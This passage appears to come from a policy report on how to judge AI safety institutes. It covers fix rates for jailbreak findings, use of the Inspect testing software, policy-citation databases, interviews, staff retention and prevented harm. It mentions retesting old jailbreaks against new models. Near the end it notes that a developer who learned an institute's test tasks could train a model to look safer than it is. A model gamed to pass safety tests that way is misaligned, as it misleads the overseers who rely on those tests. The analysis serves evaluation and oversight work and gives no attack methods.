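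Publishing the fix rate by severity helps only if somebody other than the testers checks the severity ratings. The developer shouldn't do this alone, because it benefits when a fault it hasn't fixed is rated as minor.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. An institute can't publish a jailbreak while it still works, and some findings about biology should probably stay secret forever. So the public mostly hears about faults after a company has corrected them, and often from the company. Suppose a developer fixes 12 findings and ignores 12, then publishes a post about 5 of the fixes. The post could be accurate, and readers still wouldn't know that the fix rate was 50 per cent.

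An institute could publish totals for each severity level every six months without describing any fault. If so few developers take part that readers could work out whose faults they were, each report could cover a longer period. The institute could also agree with developers to publish the details of a fault some months after a successful retest. It should settle these rules before testing starts rather than after an embarrassing finding.

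Fixes can also stop working. A developer may retrain a filter and reopen an old gap, or release a new model without the earlier protection. Attackers may get around a patch by slightly changing the attack. The institute should keep every jailbreak that once worked and try it against each new release. This takes little work because the attacks have already been found. OpenAI has done something similar, using a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring.

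Institutes should report findings about open-weight models separately, because a developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. If 10 of the 40 findings concerned such models, the fix rate couldn't exceed 75 per cent, however willing the developers were. An institute judged on the combined rate would have a reason to stop testing open-weight models, even though their faults last longest. It should also report any change that the developer made to its next model.

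## Measuring use of the institutes' software, research and advice

The fix rate covers only what an institute reports to developers. Institutes also write software that other testers run, publish research, and advise officials. To judge these activities, an evaluator has to find out who uses the work and what they use it for.

### What Inspect does and who runs it

To test whether a model can break into a small computer network, a tester has to give it the task, let it run commands in a sealed environment where it can't damage anything, record each step and decide whether it succeeded. The tester then has to repeat this many times, with other models, in exactly the same way.

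Inspect is UK AISI's open-source testing platform. Its documentation, *Inspect*, describes ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving models tools, holding conversations of several turns and having a second model grade the answers. Other programmers can add extensions. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 finished tests.

In *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, which announced a guide to its wider testing systems, UK AISI named two outside users of its Inspect software. A member of METR's technical staff called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations, and METR has built its own platform for large tests on top of it. Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect and now builds all its new evaluations with it. AISI added that other government institutions had adopted Inspect, but didn't name them.

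On Manifund, a website where projects look for funding, the maintainers of Inspect Evals list the American institute, METR and AISI itself among the users of their collection. They have a reason to mention their most impressive users, but METR's own statement makes the list believable.

Public lists can also miss real users. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, invites users of AI tools to describe what they did with them in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The entry for Inspect has no use cases, even though METR uses the tool and can't easily do without it.

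### From downloads to dependence

The table ranks the evidence that people use a tool, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | A computer fetched the software | Automated systems fetch the same tool again and again |
| Outside contributors | Somebody cared enough to improve it | Correcting a spelling mistake counts the same as a year's work |
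| Named users | An organisation says it uses the tool | "Uses" can mean a single trial |
| Published results | The tool produced evidence that others can read | Confidential tests never appear |
| Dependence | Users would lose something if the tool disappeared | Users may exaggerate to please the institute |

Download counts are easy to collect but are an unreliable measure of use, because they include repeated automatic installations. If one company's automatic checks reinstall Inspect 100 times a day, they generate 3,000 downloads in a 30-day month, ten times as many as 300 researchers who each install it once.

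The number of contributors is a better indicator because improving software takes some effort. The AI Security Institute (AISI) counted over 50 contributors to Inspect in 2024, including people from other institutes and from frontier developers, and reported more than 240 in a later post. The number grew nearly fivefold in about two years, which is a good sign. But the total is cumulative, like AISI's count of models tested, and it doesn't show how many of the 240 work for AISI. An institute should publish the number of outsiders who contributed in the past 12 months.

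A named user is more informative when evaluators also know how many staff run the tool and when they last used it. Evaluators should also distinguish actual users from intended ones. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper on running Inspect Evals, lists the audiences that the collection serves, such as researchers who study the science of evaluation. The list helps explain the project but isn't evidence that any particular person in those audiences has used it.

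Published results show that somebody finished work with Inspect. An evaluator could search each year's evaluation papers and developers' system cards for tests run with it. If 30 of 120 such documents report results from Inspect, its share is 25 per cent. The share can fall even when the number of documents using Inspect rises, which would show that testers were choosing other tools. This measure will always understate use, because much of the most important testing is confidential.

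The strongest evidence of a tool's impact is the work its users would have to do without it. METR, for example, would have to rebuild the platform it runs on top of Inspect. Apollo gave AISI a rough estimate of this work when it praised features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

Apollo's case also shows how to estimate the counterfactual. Apollo already had a working framework, so without Inspect it would have kept testing models, only with fewer features and more maintenance. AISI therefore saved Apollo time. If ten organisations each saved six months of an engineer's work and spent two months switching over, the net saving would be 40 months. This may be less than the time AISI has spent writing and maintaining Inspect. But each new user adds to the saving and makes little extra work for AISI, so the balance should improve as more organisations adopt Inspect.

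Relying on Inspect also has drawbacks. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research listed having less control over big design decisions and giving up software it had built for its own needs. It warned that, in the worst case, differences in design could seriously slow its work. If most of the world's testers use one tool, a fault that makes models look weaker than they are will also mislead all of them at once. Wide use is therefore evidence that Inspect is useful, but an evaluator needs other evidence to judge the quality of the tests people run on it.

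### Academic citations

The usual way to measure the use of research is to count how often other researchers cite it. Raw counts are unfair because researchers in some fields cite far more than those in others, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Field-weighted citation impact corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, type and age, so a score of 1 is the world average.

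Suppose an institute publishes three papers.

| Paper | Citations | Average for comparable papers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0.0 |

The three scores average 1.17, 17 per cent above the world average, even though two of the papers did badly. Dividing all 34 citations by the 23 expected gives 1.48. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, a study of a policy database, point out that specialists still disagree about which method is right. An institute that doesn't state its method can pick whichever gives the higher score.

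DSIT uses this indicator for British research as a whole. The UK scored 1.54 in 2022, down from 1.58 the year before, which means its papers received 54 per cent more citations than the world average. The department attributed the fall largely to the growing number of papers from China and India. This is plausible, because the score compares a country with the rest of the world and can fall without its research getting worse.

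The publication delay alone makes the national figure useless for judging AISI. The latest score covers the year before the government founded the institute, so it includes no AISI papers. New figures come out every two or three years, and DSIT hasn't set a date for the next ones.

An institute could calculate its own score every year, but the scores of recent papers are erratic because a single citation can change them greatly. If comparable papers average half a citation after six months, a paper with one citation scores 2, or twice the world average, and a paper with none scores 0.

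The method also needs a group of comparable publications, which much of an institute's work doesn't have. AISI's persuasion study appeared in *Science* and fits the method well. A preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, fits less well because some people will cite it and others will cite the journal version. A blog post about a new model's hacking ability has no world average to compare it with. A classified report can't collect public citations, though it may be the institute's most influential work that year.

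If ministers judged an institute by this score, its staff would have a reason to hold back urgent results for a journal article. Szomszor and Adie note that citation indicators have already distorted how academics behave. Academic citations also measure use by the wrong audience for much of an institute's work, because the officials it wants to inform rarely write academic papers.

### How databases find citations in policy documents

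Officials do write strategies, guidance and consultation papers, and several companies run databases that track references to research in these documents. The largest is probably Overton, which started in 2019. Its policy documents come from think tanks, international organisations and parliaments as well as governments.

Overton's software collects documents from the public websites of organisations on its list. It then extracts the text and looks for strings that resemble references, with a title, a source and a year. It searches for each one in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, to find the work's permanent identifier (DOI). For references to other policy documents, it searches the documents it already holds.

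Any of these steps can miss references to an institute's work. The software can't collect documents that governments don't put online, or find a reference in a phrase like "the institute's tests have shown", which gives no title or year. It may also miss preprints, because the preprint server that many AI researchers use registers its DOIs with DataCite rather than Crossref. A search of Crossref alone might therefore not find a paper that never appeared in a journal. For example, the preprint of *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Overton, has a DataCite identifier, and the journal version has a different one. An institute should search for both identifiers.

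Reports that never appear in journals are less of a problem for citation tracking than they used to be. Overton counts about 10 million citations from one policy document to another, as well as about 28 million to scholarly works. It promotes the policy-to-policy index to agencies and think tanks that don't always publish in academic journals. An institute should use it too, since an academic index would probably leave out documents like AISI's Trends Report.

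### How far to trust the databases

Most policy documents contain no references that the software can find. Murat and colleagues found that 7.7 per cent of the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025 cited scholarly work. The share was 31.0 per cent for think tanks, 20.9 per cent for intergovernmental organisations and 4.7 per cent for governments.

Government documents give references less often than think-tank documents, which seriously biases citation counts for a body whose main audience is government. Suppose 100 documents from each group relied on an institute's papers, and each group gave references at its usual rate. Overton would show about 5 citations from governments and 31 from think tanks. An outsider would conclude that the institute had influenced think tanks but had little effect on governments, although both groups had used its work equally.

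Language has a similar effect. English documents make up 67.1 per cent of Overton's collection but contain 83.3 per cent of its scholarly references. Japan supplies more documents than almost any other country, but Overton's software finds few references in them. Murat and colleagues explain that the software works best on Western styles of reference and poorly on local research that has no DOI. Japan's institute could therefore have as much influence at home as AISI has in Britain and still receive a far lower count.

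Documents about health, the economy or the environment cite research much more often than documents about politics or law. Advice on AI security will often fall into the second group.

Policy citations are also slow to appear. Szomszor and Adie found that the research cited in policy documents is about ten years old on average, and AISI is only three years old. They set 250 cited papers a year as the minimum for a fair comparison in a subject, and only one of the 13 computer science subjects reached it in every year from 2000 to 2020. A field-weighted score for policy citations would therefore be less reliable for AI research than for medicine or economics.

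Checks of the databases' accuracy give mixed results. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate are policy document mentions?*, examined 2,079 records from Altmetric, a competitor of Overton that tracks mentions of research online. In 13 per cent of the records, the policy document didn't mention the research. More than half contained minor transcription errors. Overton's error rate could be higher or lower, so an institute should check a sample of its own results instead of assuming the same rate.

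The choice of database changes the result far more than these errors do. In *Policy Citations tracked by Overton.io versus Altmetric.com*, Maleki and Holmberg looked up 18,996 social science publications from Finnish universities and research institutes. Overton showed policy citations for 4,202 of them and Altmetric for 984. An institute that switched from Altmetric to Overton could therefore report that its influence had quadrupled when only its database had changed. In one of their examples of how duplicates arise, Overton listed what seems to be the same United Nations report twice, once under the UN agency that wrote it and once under the government of Uganda.

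It is harder to test whether a high count means real influence. Szomszor and Adie compared Overton's policy citations with what British academics had told their funders about 67,702 research projects. The correlation between a project's policy citations and its self-reported influence on policy was 0.42, which means that differences in citations account for about 18% of the differences in reported influence. When they counted only the reports of being cited in policy documents and similar reviews, the correlation dropped to 0.32. It should have risen if both sources were recording the same citations.

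Szomszor and Adie still considered the results encouraging, and in some subjects the match was much closer. But the company that runs Overton paid for the study, and Adie works there. The self-reports are also an imperfect standard, because only 7 per cent of projects claimed any influence on policy and academics have good reasons to exaggerate their influence.

### A procedure for counting and coding citations

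An institute can still learn a lot from these databases if someone reads the results. This work has four stages, and an example with invented numbers shows how much each stage removes.

The institute first lists everything it published in the period, including papers, reports, blog posts, guidance and software. For each item, it records every title, DOI and web address. It also lists its own past names, because a search for "AI Security Institute" would miss documents that use only an old name. Searching for the abbreviation "AISI" returns irrelevant results, because many engineering documents use it for the American Iron and Steel Institute.

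Next, the institute searches in several ways. The United Nations University (UNU) uses five kinds of search in Overton, including searches for documents that formally cite its papers, documents that name one of its institutes anywhere in the text, and citations that Overton has already linked to the university. The search by name matters most for an AI institute, because a search for formal references could easily miss documents such as the British government's open letter to business leaders about Mythos.

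The third stage is cleaning, in which staff check each record against the document itself and remove false matches and duplicates. Suppose the searches return 200 records, including 26 false matches and 24 duplicates. Cleaning leaves 150, of which 60 come from the institute's own government.

The headline figure should exclude the government's own citations. Overton includes parliamentary transcripts, so a minister who praised the institute in ten debates could add ten records. Some of these citations are still worth reporting, because informing its own government is one of the institute's main purposes. Suppose there are 60, and 45 come from the institute itself, its parent department or ministers defending its budget. The evaluator should remove those 45 and report the other 15 in a separate column, because they come from departments that didn't have to mention the institute, such as a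 health or transport ministry.

In the last stage, two people read the relevant passage in each of the remaining 105 documents and decide how the author used the institute's work.

| Code | Meaning | Outside documents | Other departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Appears only in a bibliography or a list of organisations | 30 | 3 |
| Background | Helps to describe the topic | 35 | 4 |
| Support | Backs up an argument that the author makes | 17 | 3 |
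| Basis | A recommendation or rule rests on the institute's finding | 6 | 3 |
| Adoption | The author uses the institute's method, tool or threshold | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 90 | 15 |

The institute could have announced 200 policy citations, but only 13 of the 105 documents relied on its work in a way that probably affected their content. Other departments account for 5 of those 13 documents but only 15 of the 105, so officials were more likely than outsiders to make serious use of the work. The citation total alone would not have shown this.

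The two readers should work separately, and at least one shouldn't work for the institute. Their rate of agreement can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. In the example, 92 of the 105 documents, or 88 per cent, received one of the three weaker codes. Two people who assigned weak and strong codes at random in those proportions would still agree about 79 per cent of the time (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12). If the readers agreed on 85 per cent, they would have done only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.85 − 0.79) ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. The readers would then need clearer definitions and would have to code the documents again.

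Coding the documents takes two readers only 70 hours, at 20 minutes per document. The institute should publish the list of documents with their codes.

### Decoration and invisible influence

Even careful coding can't show whether a cited report influenced the document that cites it. Suppose an official decides in January to spend more on laboratory security and writes the plan in February. In March a colleague asks for evidence, and the official adds a footnote to an institute's report. The readers would probably code the citation as "basis" because it supports a central recommendation, even though the recommendation would have been the same without the report.

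Authors also cite well-known bodies to borrow their authority. Each citation makes the next official more likely to think of the same institute, so a famous institute's citation count grows faster than its usefulness. Counting these citations measures reputation, which has some value when an institute asks a developer for access, but a report shouldn't present the count as influence on policy.

A larger problem is probably that advice can be used without being cited. AISI gave the Zero Energy results to the Prime Minister before it published them, and any decision he based on them may never appear in a public document. If a telephone call stops a department from buying an unsafe system, no published paper will record it. Institutes give much of their most valuable advice in private, at short notice and on classified subjects, and this is the work that citations record least well.

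An institute that cared about its citation count would move effort from private advice to publications. Its managers might not notice the shift, because every published indicator would be improving.

### Interviews and document tracing

To find out whether an institute's advice was used, evaluators can ask the people who made the decisions and check their answers against the papers they had at the time. They can follow a piece of advice forwards and ask what each recipient did with it, or start from a decision and work backwards to find what shaped it. Working backwards is harder for the institute to influence, provided that somebody else chooses which decisions to study.

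Document tracing means arranging the drafts, briefing notes, emails and minutes by date. Suppose the institute briefed a department on 3 March. If a draft from 1 March contains the new policy, the briefing didn't cause it. If the policy first appears on 10 March, in the briefing's wording, the briefing was very likely the cause. The final document and its footnotes could be identical in both cases.

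In the interviews, the evaluator should ask officials what influenced them before mentioning the institute, because otherwise most people will politely agree that it was helpful. The evaluator should then ask what they would have done without the advice, and interview the institute's staff separately. A claim is fairly reliable if it appears in both sets of interviews and in the documents, but not if only the institute's staff remember it.

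Britain has tried something like this on a large scale in the Research Excellence Framework, its national assessment of university research. In 2014, universities had to submit case studies of what their research had changed outside academia. Each was four pages long and cited up to six pieces of research, and expert reviewers graded it from one star to four. Of the 6,637 case studies that Szomszor and Adie used, about 20 per cent dealt with informing government policy and 17 per cent with parliamentary scrutiny. The evidence in many of them included citations in policy documents, so case studies and citation tracking can support each other.

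The case studies also give a rough idea of what a citation count would miss. They referred to 24,945 pieces of research with a DOI, but Szomszor and Adie could use Overton's policy citations for only 4,292 (17 per cent). Many of the others had effects unrelated to policy, such as a new product, so the gap overstates how much policy influence Overton failed to record. Some had policy citations but belonged to subjects too small for a fair comparison.

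Szomszor and Adie checked whether universities with many highly cited papers also had many four-star case studies. The correlation was 0.52 in economics and 0.46 in education, but only 0.07 in politics and international studies, which is no better than chance. This is surprising, because politics is one of the subjects where policy citations should matter most. The comparison is crude, since the scores of individual case studies are secret and most of the case studies weren't about policy. It still gives an institute little reason to replace case studies with a count of policy citations.

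One weakness of the case studies is that universities chose and wrote the ones they submitted. An institute that did the same would present its three best cases every year. It could avoid this by logging all its advice and drawing cases from the log at random. Each entry needs only the date, the recipient, the question and the recommendation.

Suppose the log contains 60 briefings in a year and an evaluator investigates 15 of them. In nine cases, the official says the briefing affected a decision, and in four of those the documents confirm it. The evaluator can report that 27 per cent of the sample had a documented effect. With such a small sample, the true share for all 60 could be from about 10 to 50 per cent. Although the range is wide, it gives an estimate for all the institute's advice, which three chosen stories can't provide.

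The interviews should take place within about six months, before officials forget or change jobs. The evaluator can usually trace the institute's work only as far as the decision, since finding out whether the decision prevented any harm takes other methods.

The log should also include advice that officials rejected, with their reasons. If an institute received credit only for accepted advice, its staff would soon learn to recommend what officials already wanted to do.

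## Measuring technical expertise and whether it stays

An institute needs staff who understand the subject to produce useful advice, tests, findings and software. If those experts leave, every other indicator will eventually get worse. Staff records can give early warning because they show resignations as they happen, while a fix rate may take a year to fall.

Expertise also matters because a government without it has to rely on what developers say about their own models. Britain was close to this position in June 2023, when DSIT employed one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). He left the civil service in August 2024, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported. A year earlier, his departure would have left the department with no AI researchers, but by August 2024 AISI had more than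 30.

### What research on other agencies has found

Nobody seems to have tested whether expertise makes an AI institute more effective. There are only about ten institutes, all young, so there is too little data. Economists have studied the question in older parts of government, though.

Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, examined US federal offices that buy services and building works. Because better offices might get easier contracts, they estimated the effect of competence using the deaths of certain employees, which change an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. However, a death can also disrupt an office in ways unrelated to lost skill. Cooperation among colleagues seemed to explain much of the effect, and a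 count of impressive CVs would not measure that cooperation.

In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) analysed 16 million public purchases in Russia and found that the officials and organisations doing the buying accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in the price of near-identical goods. The people and the organisation both matter, so an expert who moves from an institute to another department may lose some of their usefulness.

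The best evidence on turnover comes from Brazil. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where a new party narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. The new mayors replaced more staff, and test scores in the schools they controlled were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Local schools that the mayor didn't control showed no such drop, so a general upheaval in the town probably wasn't the cause.

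This effect is small, but a school system has thousands of teachers who can do each other's jobs, while an institute may have two people who understand a particular biology test. Turnover could therefore hurt an institute much more, but these studies can't show how much more.

### Staff numbers at the British institute

AISI's first researchers worked in its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had 14 of them at the time of a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. The latest official figure is "over 100" technical staff, which DSIT reported in July 2026.

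The team has grown, but the definition seems to have widened from "AI researchers" to "technical staff", which could include engineers who do no research. "Over 100" is also a minimum, so ministers could have kept using the phrase even if the team had grown to 140 and then shrunk to 105. None of these totals comes with a figure for how many people left, so outsiders can't calculate retention from them.

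Other official numbers are easy to misread. In February 2024 Saqib Bhatti, then a minister, told Parliament that the AI Policy Directorate and AISI together had roughly 200 officials. Using that figure as the size of AISI's technical team, which then had 23 people, would overstate it almost ninefold.

AISI's move between departments could also distort retention figures. The government's main website places the AI Security Institute in the Cabinet Office, while the institute's own site still places it in DSIT. Counting staff by department could make the move look like more than 100 experts leaving DSIT and more than 100 joining the Cabinet Office, even if all of them had stayed at the institute.

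### Recruitment and pay

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition. The law allows exceptions, which the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes as a way for departments to get highly specialist skills for a fixed period. The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, learned from AISI that candidates for AISI jobs usually expected to start about a week after applying.

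From 2024 the commission tried "Class Approvals". It agreed in advance on a type of role and a way of assessing candidates, and AISI could then hire a small number of people within those limits. The commission monitored the hires and later gave DSIT a larger allowance. The commission also publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2, a senior grade, and above, which is a useful first-hand record but will leave out most of the researchers.

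The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page describes a hiring process that would be hard to fit into a week. Technical candidates submit a CV and short statement, complete one or two skills assessments and attend two to four interviews. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules.

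Technical staff get a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". AISI also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary into a pension. The page gives no amounts, and there doesn't seem to be an official series of AISI's pay over time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI recruits well despite paying less than the private sector, but they don't say how much less.

An evaluator who wants to measure the pay gap between AISI and developers should compare total pay. Suppose an AISI researcher gets a base salary of £60,000, an allowance of £50,000 and a pension contribution of £17,382, for a total of £127,382. Comparing only the base salary with a developer's salary would make AISI look far less competitive than it is. Calculating the pension contribution on the salary plus the allowance, instead of on the salary alone, would overstate the total by £14,485.

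### Changes at the top in London and Washington

The public can track arrivals and departures only among an institute's leaders. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* page listed six people: director Oliver Ilott, chair Ian Hogarth, chief technology officer Jade Leung, and research directors Chris Summerfield, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal.

Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ilott later that year, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete had taken over by early September 2026, when the Business and Trade Committee complained to him that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting. By the end of November he shared the job with Burnikell, and they wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026)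 as AISI's directors.

AISI now describes Irving and Gal as former leaders. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At most two of the six therefore still held their full posts after 20 months, a retention rate of no more than 33 per cent. The rate overstates the loss, because Leung stayed on as vice-chair and as a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

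The American centre has had less stable leadership. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. An official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

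Fall was director for about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his resignation on 20 July, and Arvind Raman, the new head of the centre's parent agency, also became the centre's acting director. The centre still had no permanent director at least 111 days later, when the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* appeared on 8 November.

It is also unclear who the centre's staff work for. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, according to a report relayed by CNA. A White House official justified moving three senior staff there by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

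The Associated Press also reported "departures" but gave no number. The Commerce Department doesn't seem to publish a regular count of the centre's technical staff, so outsiders can't tell whether it has lost 5 per cent of them or half. The centre's changes of director are well documented, but they're weak evidence of whether the people who run the tests have stayed.

### Headcount and retention

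Technical headcount is the number of full-time-equivalent staff whose main job is to design, run or interpret tests or do related research. Retention is the share of the staff employed on one date who are still there on a later date.

Suppose an institute starts the year with 100 technical staff, and during the year 40 of them leave and 60 new people join. Headcount has risen 20 per cent to 120, but retention is only 60 per cent. A minister could truthfully announce record staffing even if the last person who understood an important test had left.

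How much experience an institute loses depends on who leaves. Suppose 100 staff have worked at an institute for an average of two years, which gives them 200 years of experience there between them, and 40 of them leave. The institute loses 120 of those years if the leavers averaged three years each, but only 40 if they were mostly recent recruits who averaged one. The retention rate is 60 per cent in both cases, so an institute should also publish how long its leavers had stayed.

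The pattern is easier to see if the evaluator groups staff into cohorts by the period in which they joined and counts how many remain after each year. The table uses invented numbers and assumes everyone joins on 1 January.

| Joined in | Number | Left after 1 year | Still there after 1 year | Still there after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 | 6 | 34 (85%) | 24 (60%) |
| 2025 | 50 | 10 | 40 (80%) | 25 (50%) |
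| 2026 | 60 | 18 | 42 (70%) | – |

Headcount grew from 40 at the start of 2024 to 84 a year later and 124 the year after that, while each new cohort left faster than the one before. Tracking staff by cohort also counts people who join in February and resign in October, whom a comparison of two January staff lists would miss.

Fixed-term contracts make retention figures harder to interpret. If many contracts last two years, the two-year retention figure will drop sharply even when staff are happy and the institute would like to keep them. The institute should report resignations separately from contracts that ended, along with how many people it asked to stay and how many agreed.

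Very high retention isn't always good either. Staff who left AI developers five years ago may know little about how companies now train models, and some may stay because they can't find work elsewhere.

### Vacancies, seniority and experience at developers

Vacancy time should run from the day the institute approves a post to the day somebody can do the whole job. For some posts, that period includes security vetting. AISI tells applicants that Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting, a deeper check, usually requires ten. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that clearance rules can stop experts from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. An expert from California might start work within weeks but be unable to attend the most important meetings for years.

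Average hiring time can hide a long vacancy in an important post. If an institute fills nine posts in 30 days each but takes 300 days to find a head of biology, the average is 57 days. If the biology post is still empty at the end of the year and the institute counts only filled posts, the average falls to 30 days.

Vacancy figures also need explaining. In September 2024 the Incubator for AI, a separate DSIT team that builds AI tools for government, had 43 staff against an agreed 70, a vacancy rate of 39 per cent (Parallel Parliament, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A minister explained in October that the government had paused recruitment before the general election (Parallel Parliament), so the rate was weak evidence of whether experts wanted to work there.

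Job adverts are a poor substitute for official figures. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed eight openings, but four, including one for a research director, were "expressions of interest", which may be vacancies or just a way to collect names.

Seniority is hard to define because a civil service grade reflects pay and management duties more than technical skill. GovInsider also cites rigid promotion structures as a source of frustration, so an excellent researcher may hold a junior grade. A better measure is the number of people in each risk area who could lead a full test without help. If only one person could do so in biology, the institute would lose that ability if they resigned, however senior its other staff are.

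Staff who have worked at a developer know how companies build models and which internal documents an institute could ask for. The AI Security Institute's *About* page mentions such experience among its leaders and technical staff, but doesn't say what percentage have it. An institute could report the percentage who worked at a frontier developer in the past three years, since the knowledge goes out of date quickly. It should also report how many still hold shares in a developer, because they have a financial interest in the results.

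### Surge capacity

Surge capacity is the number of qualified people an institute could move to an unexpected problem within a set time (such as three days) and keep there for a set period (such as four weeks). It is usually much smaller than headcount.

Suppose an institute has 100 technical staff and learns that a new model can break into hospital networks. Only 25 of the staff work on cyber security, 15 of those have the right clearance, and 4 of the 15 are on leave or running a test that can't stop. That leaves 11 people, or fewer than four per shift if the work has to continue around the clock in three shifts.

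Partners and former staff can add to this. In 2024 Britain and Canada agreed to create routes for secondments between their institutes. Former staff with valid clearance might also return for a month, so an institute that stays on good terms with them has a larger reserve than its payroll. An evaluator should count only people who have agreed in writing to come, because many former staff will have employers who need them in the same crisis.

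### Where departing staff go

The 40 people who left in the earlier example may still use their expertise to serve the public. Suppose 12 moved to other government departments, 10 to universities and non-profits, 14 to developers and 4 elsewhere. Retention at the institute is still 60 per cent, but 72 of the original 100 remain in government.

The same reasoning applies to recruits. Beaumont came to AISI from GCHQ, so his appointment moved expertise within the British state without adding any. An institute that hired all its staff from other agencies could increase its headcount without adding to the government's overall expertise.

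Some departures spread knowledge in ways an institute would want. Antony Declercq, AISI's former head of institutional strategy, now works on frontier AI policy at RAND Europe, a research organisation. People who join developers can improve testing there, but they may know which tasks an institute uses in its tests. A developer that learned those tasks could train its model to look safer than it is.

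A conflict of interest can also begin before an employee leaves. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Other researchers cited these patents less, which suggests that the patents were worse. An AI tester who hopes to work for a developer might similarly understate a fault.

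Research on financial regulators points partly the other way. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. Lawyers who later joined private firms generally enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show future employers their skill. Some groups showed signs of leniency, especially those based in Washington.

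The difference may come from what the next employer values. A law firm wants somebody who can win difficult cases. A developer might want somebody who finds serious faults, or somebody who doesn't make trouble, and nobody knows which is more common. So an institute shouldn't assume that a move to a developer is a success or a scandal.

The institute could record each departing employee's new employer and role when they leave and again a year later. It could also record how long they had stayed, whether their contract ended or they resigned, and which developers' models they had tested in the 12 months before they left. If, for example, 9 of the 14 who joined developers had recently tested their new employer's models, an auditor should review a sample of those tests. The auditor could compare the former employees' severity ratings with those that colleagues gave to similar faults.

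Publishing staff names would often be unfair, and people in small groups can be identified even without names. Yearly totals in broad categories would be enough for most readers. The rules on jobs after government service may change, since on 17 November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review of how they apply to senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers. Many testers are probably too junior for the review to cover, even though they know more than their directors about unpublished tests.

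### Whether an input can count as evidence

Staff are an input, and an institute full of experts could still have no effect on any model. Having capable staff doesn't guarantee output either, since the American centre stopped publishing its research while it still had people able to do it. If ministers judged an institute by headcount, its director would have good reason to hire quickly, before deciding what the new staff would do.

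A government needs some abilities before it knows when it will use them. Expertise that goes unused for a year isn't necessarily wasted, and it makes sense to check that it exists before it is needed. AISI's testers were already in place when the British government needed to warn businesses about Mythos. In June 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher and could hardly have given that warning.

Headcount also has an unusually clear counterfactual, because there is a record of how many AI researchers AISI's parent department had before the government started building the team. By contrast, nobody can say how many attacks would have happened without AISI. The headcount comparison leaves out experts in GCHQ and elsewhere, and some of the new staff might have joined government anyway, but these factors are too small to explain a rise from one to more than 100.

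This reply works only if the capacity is real, and staff records alone aren't enough to prove that. Once a year, an outside evaluator could run an unannounced exercise that gives the institute an unfamiliar model and a plausible emergency. The evaluator would record how many qualified people arrived within three days, how long they took to brief a minister, and which normal work had to stop.

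## Estimating harm that did not happen

Governments staff AI safety institutes with experts to reduce the number of disasters, but an institute can't easily prove that it prevented one. Suppose nobody uses AI to start an epidemic in the next ten years. AISI would want some of the credit, and so would the developers who trained their models to refuse, the non-profits that tested those models, and the police. It's also possible that nobody would have started one anyway.

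### The attribution problem

After an epidemic, investigators can work backwards from the patients, the laboratory and perhaps a record of conversations with a chatbot, but an epidemic that didn't happen leaves nothing to investigate. Such an epidemic is also unlikely in any given year, so people should expect a year without one whether or not the institute exists.

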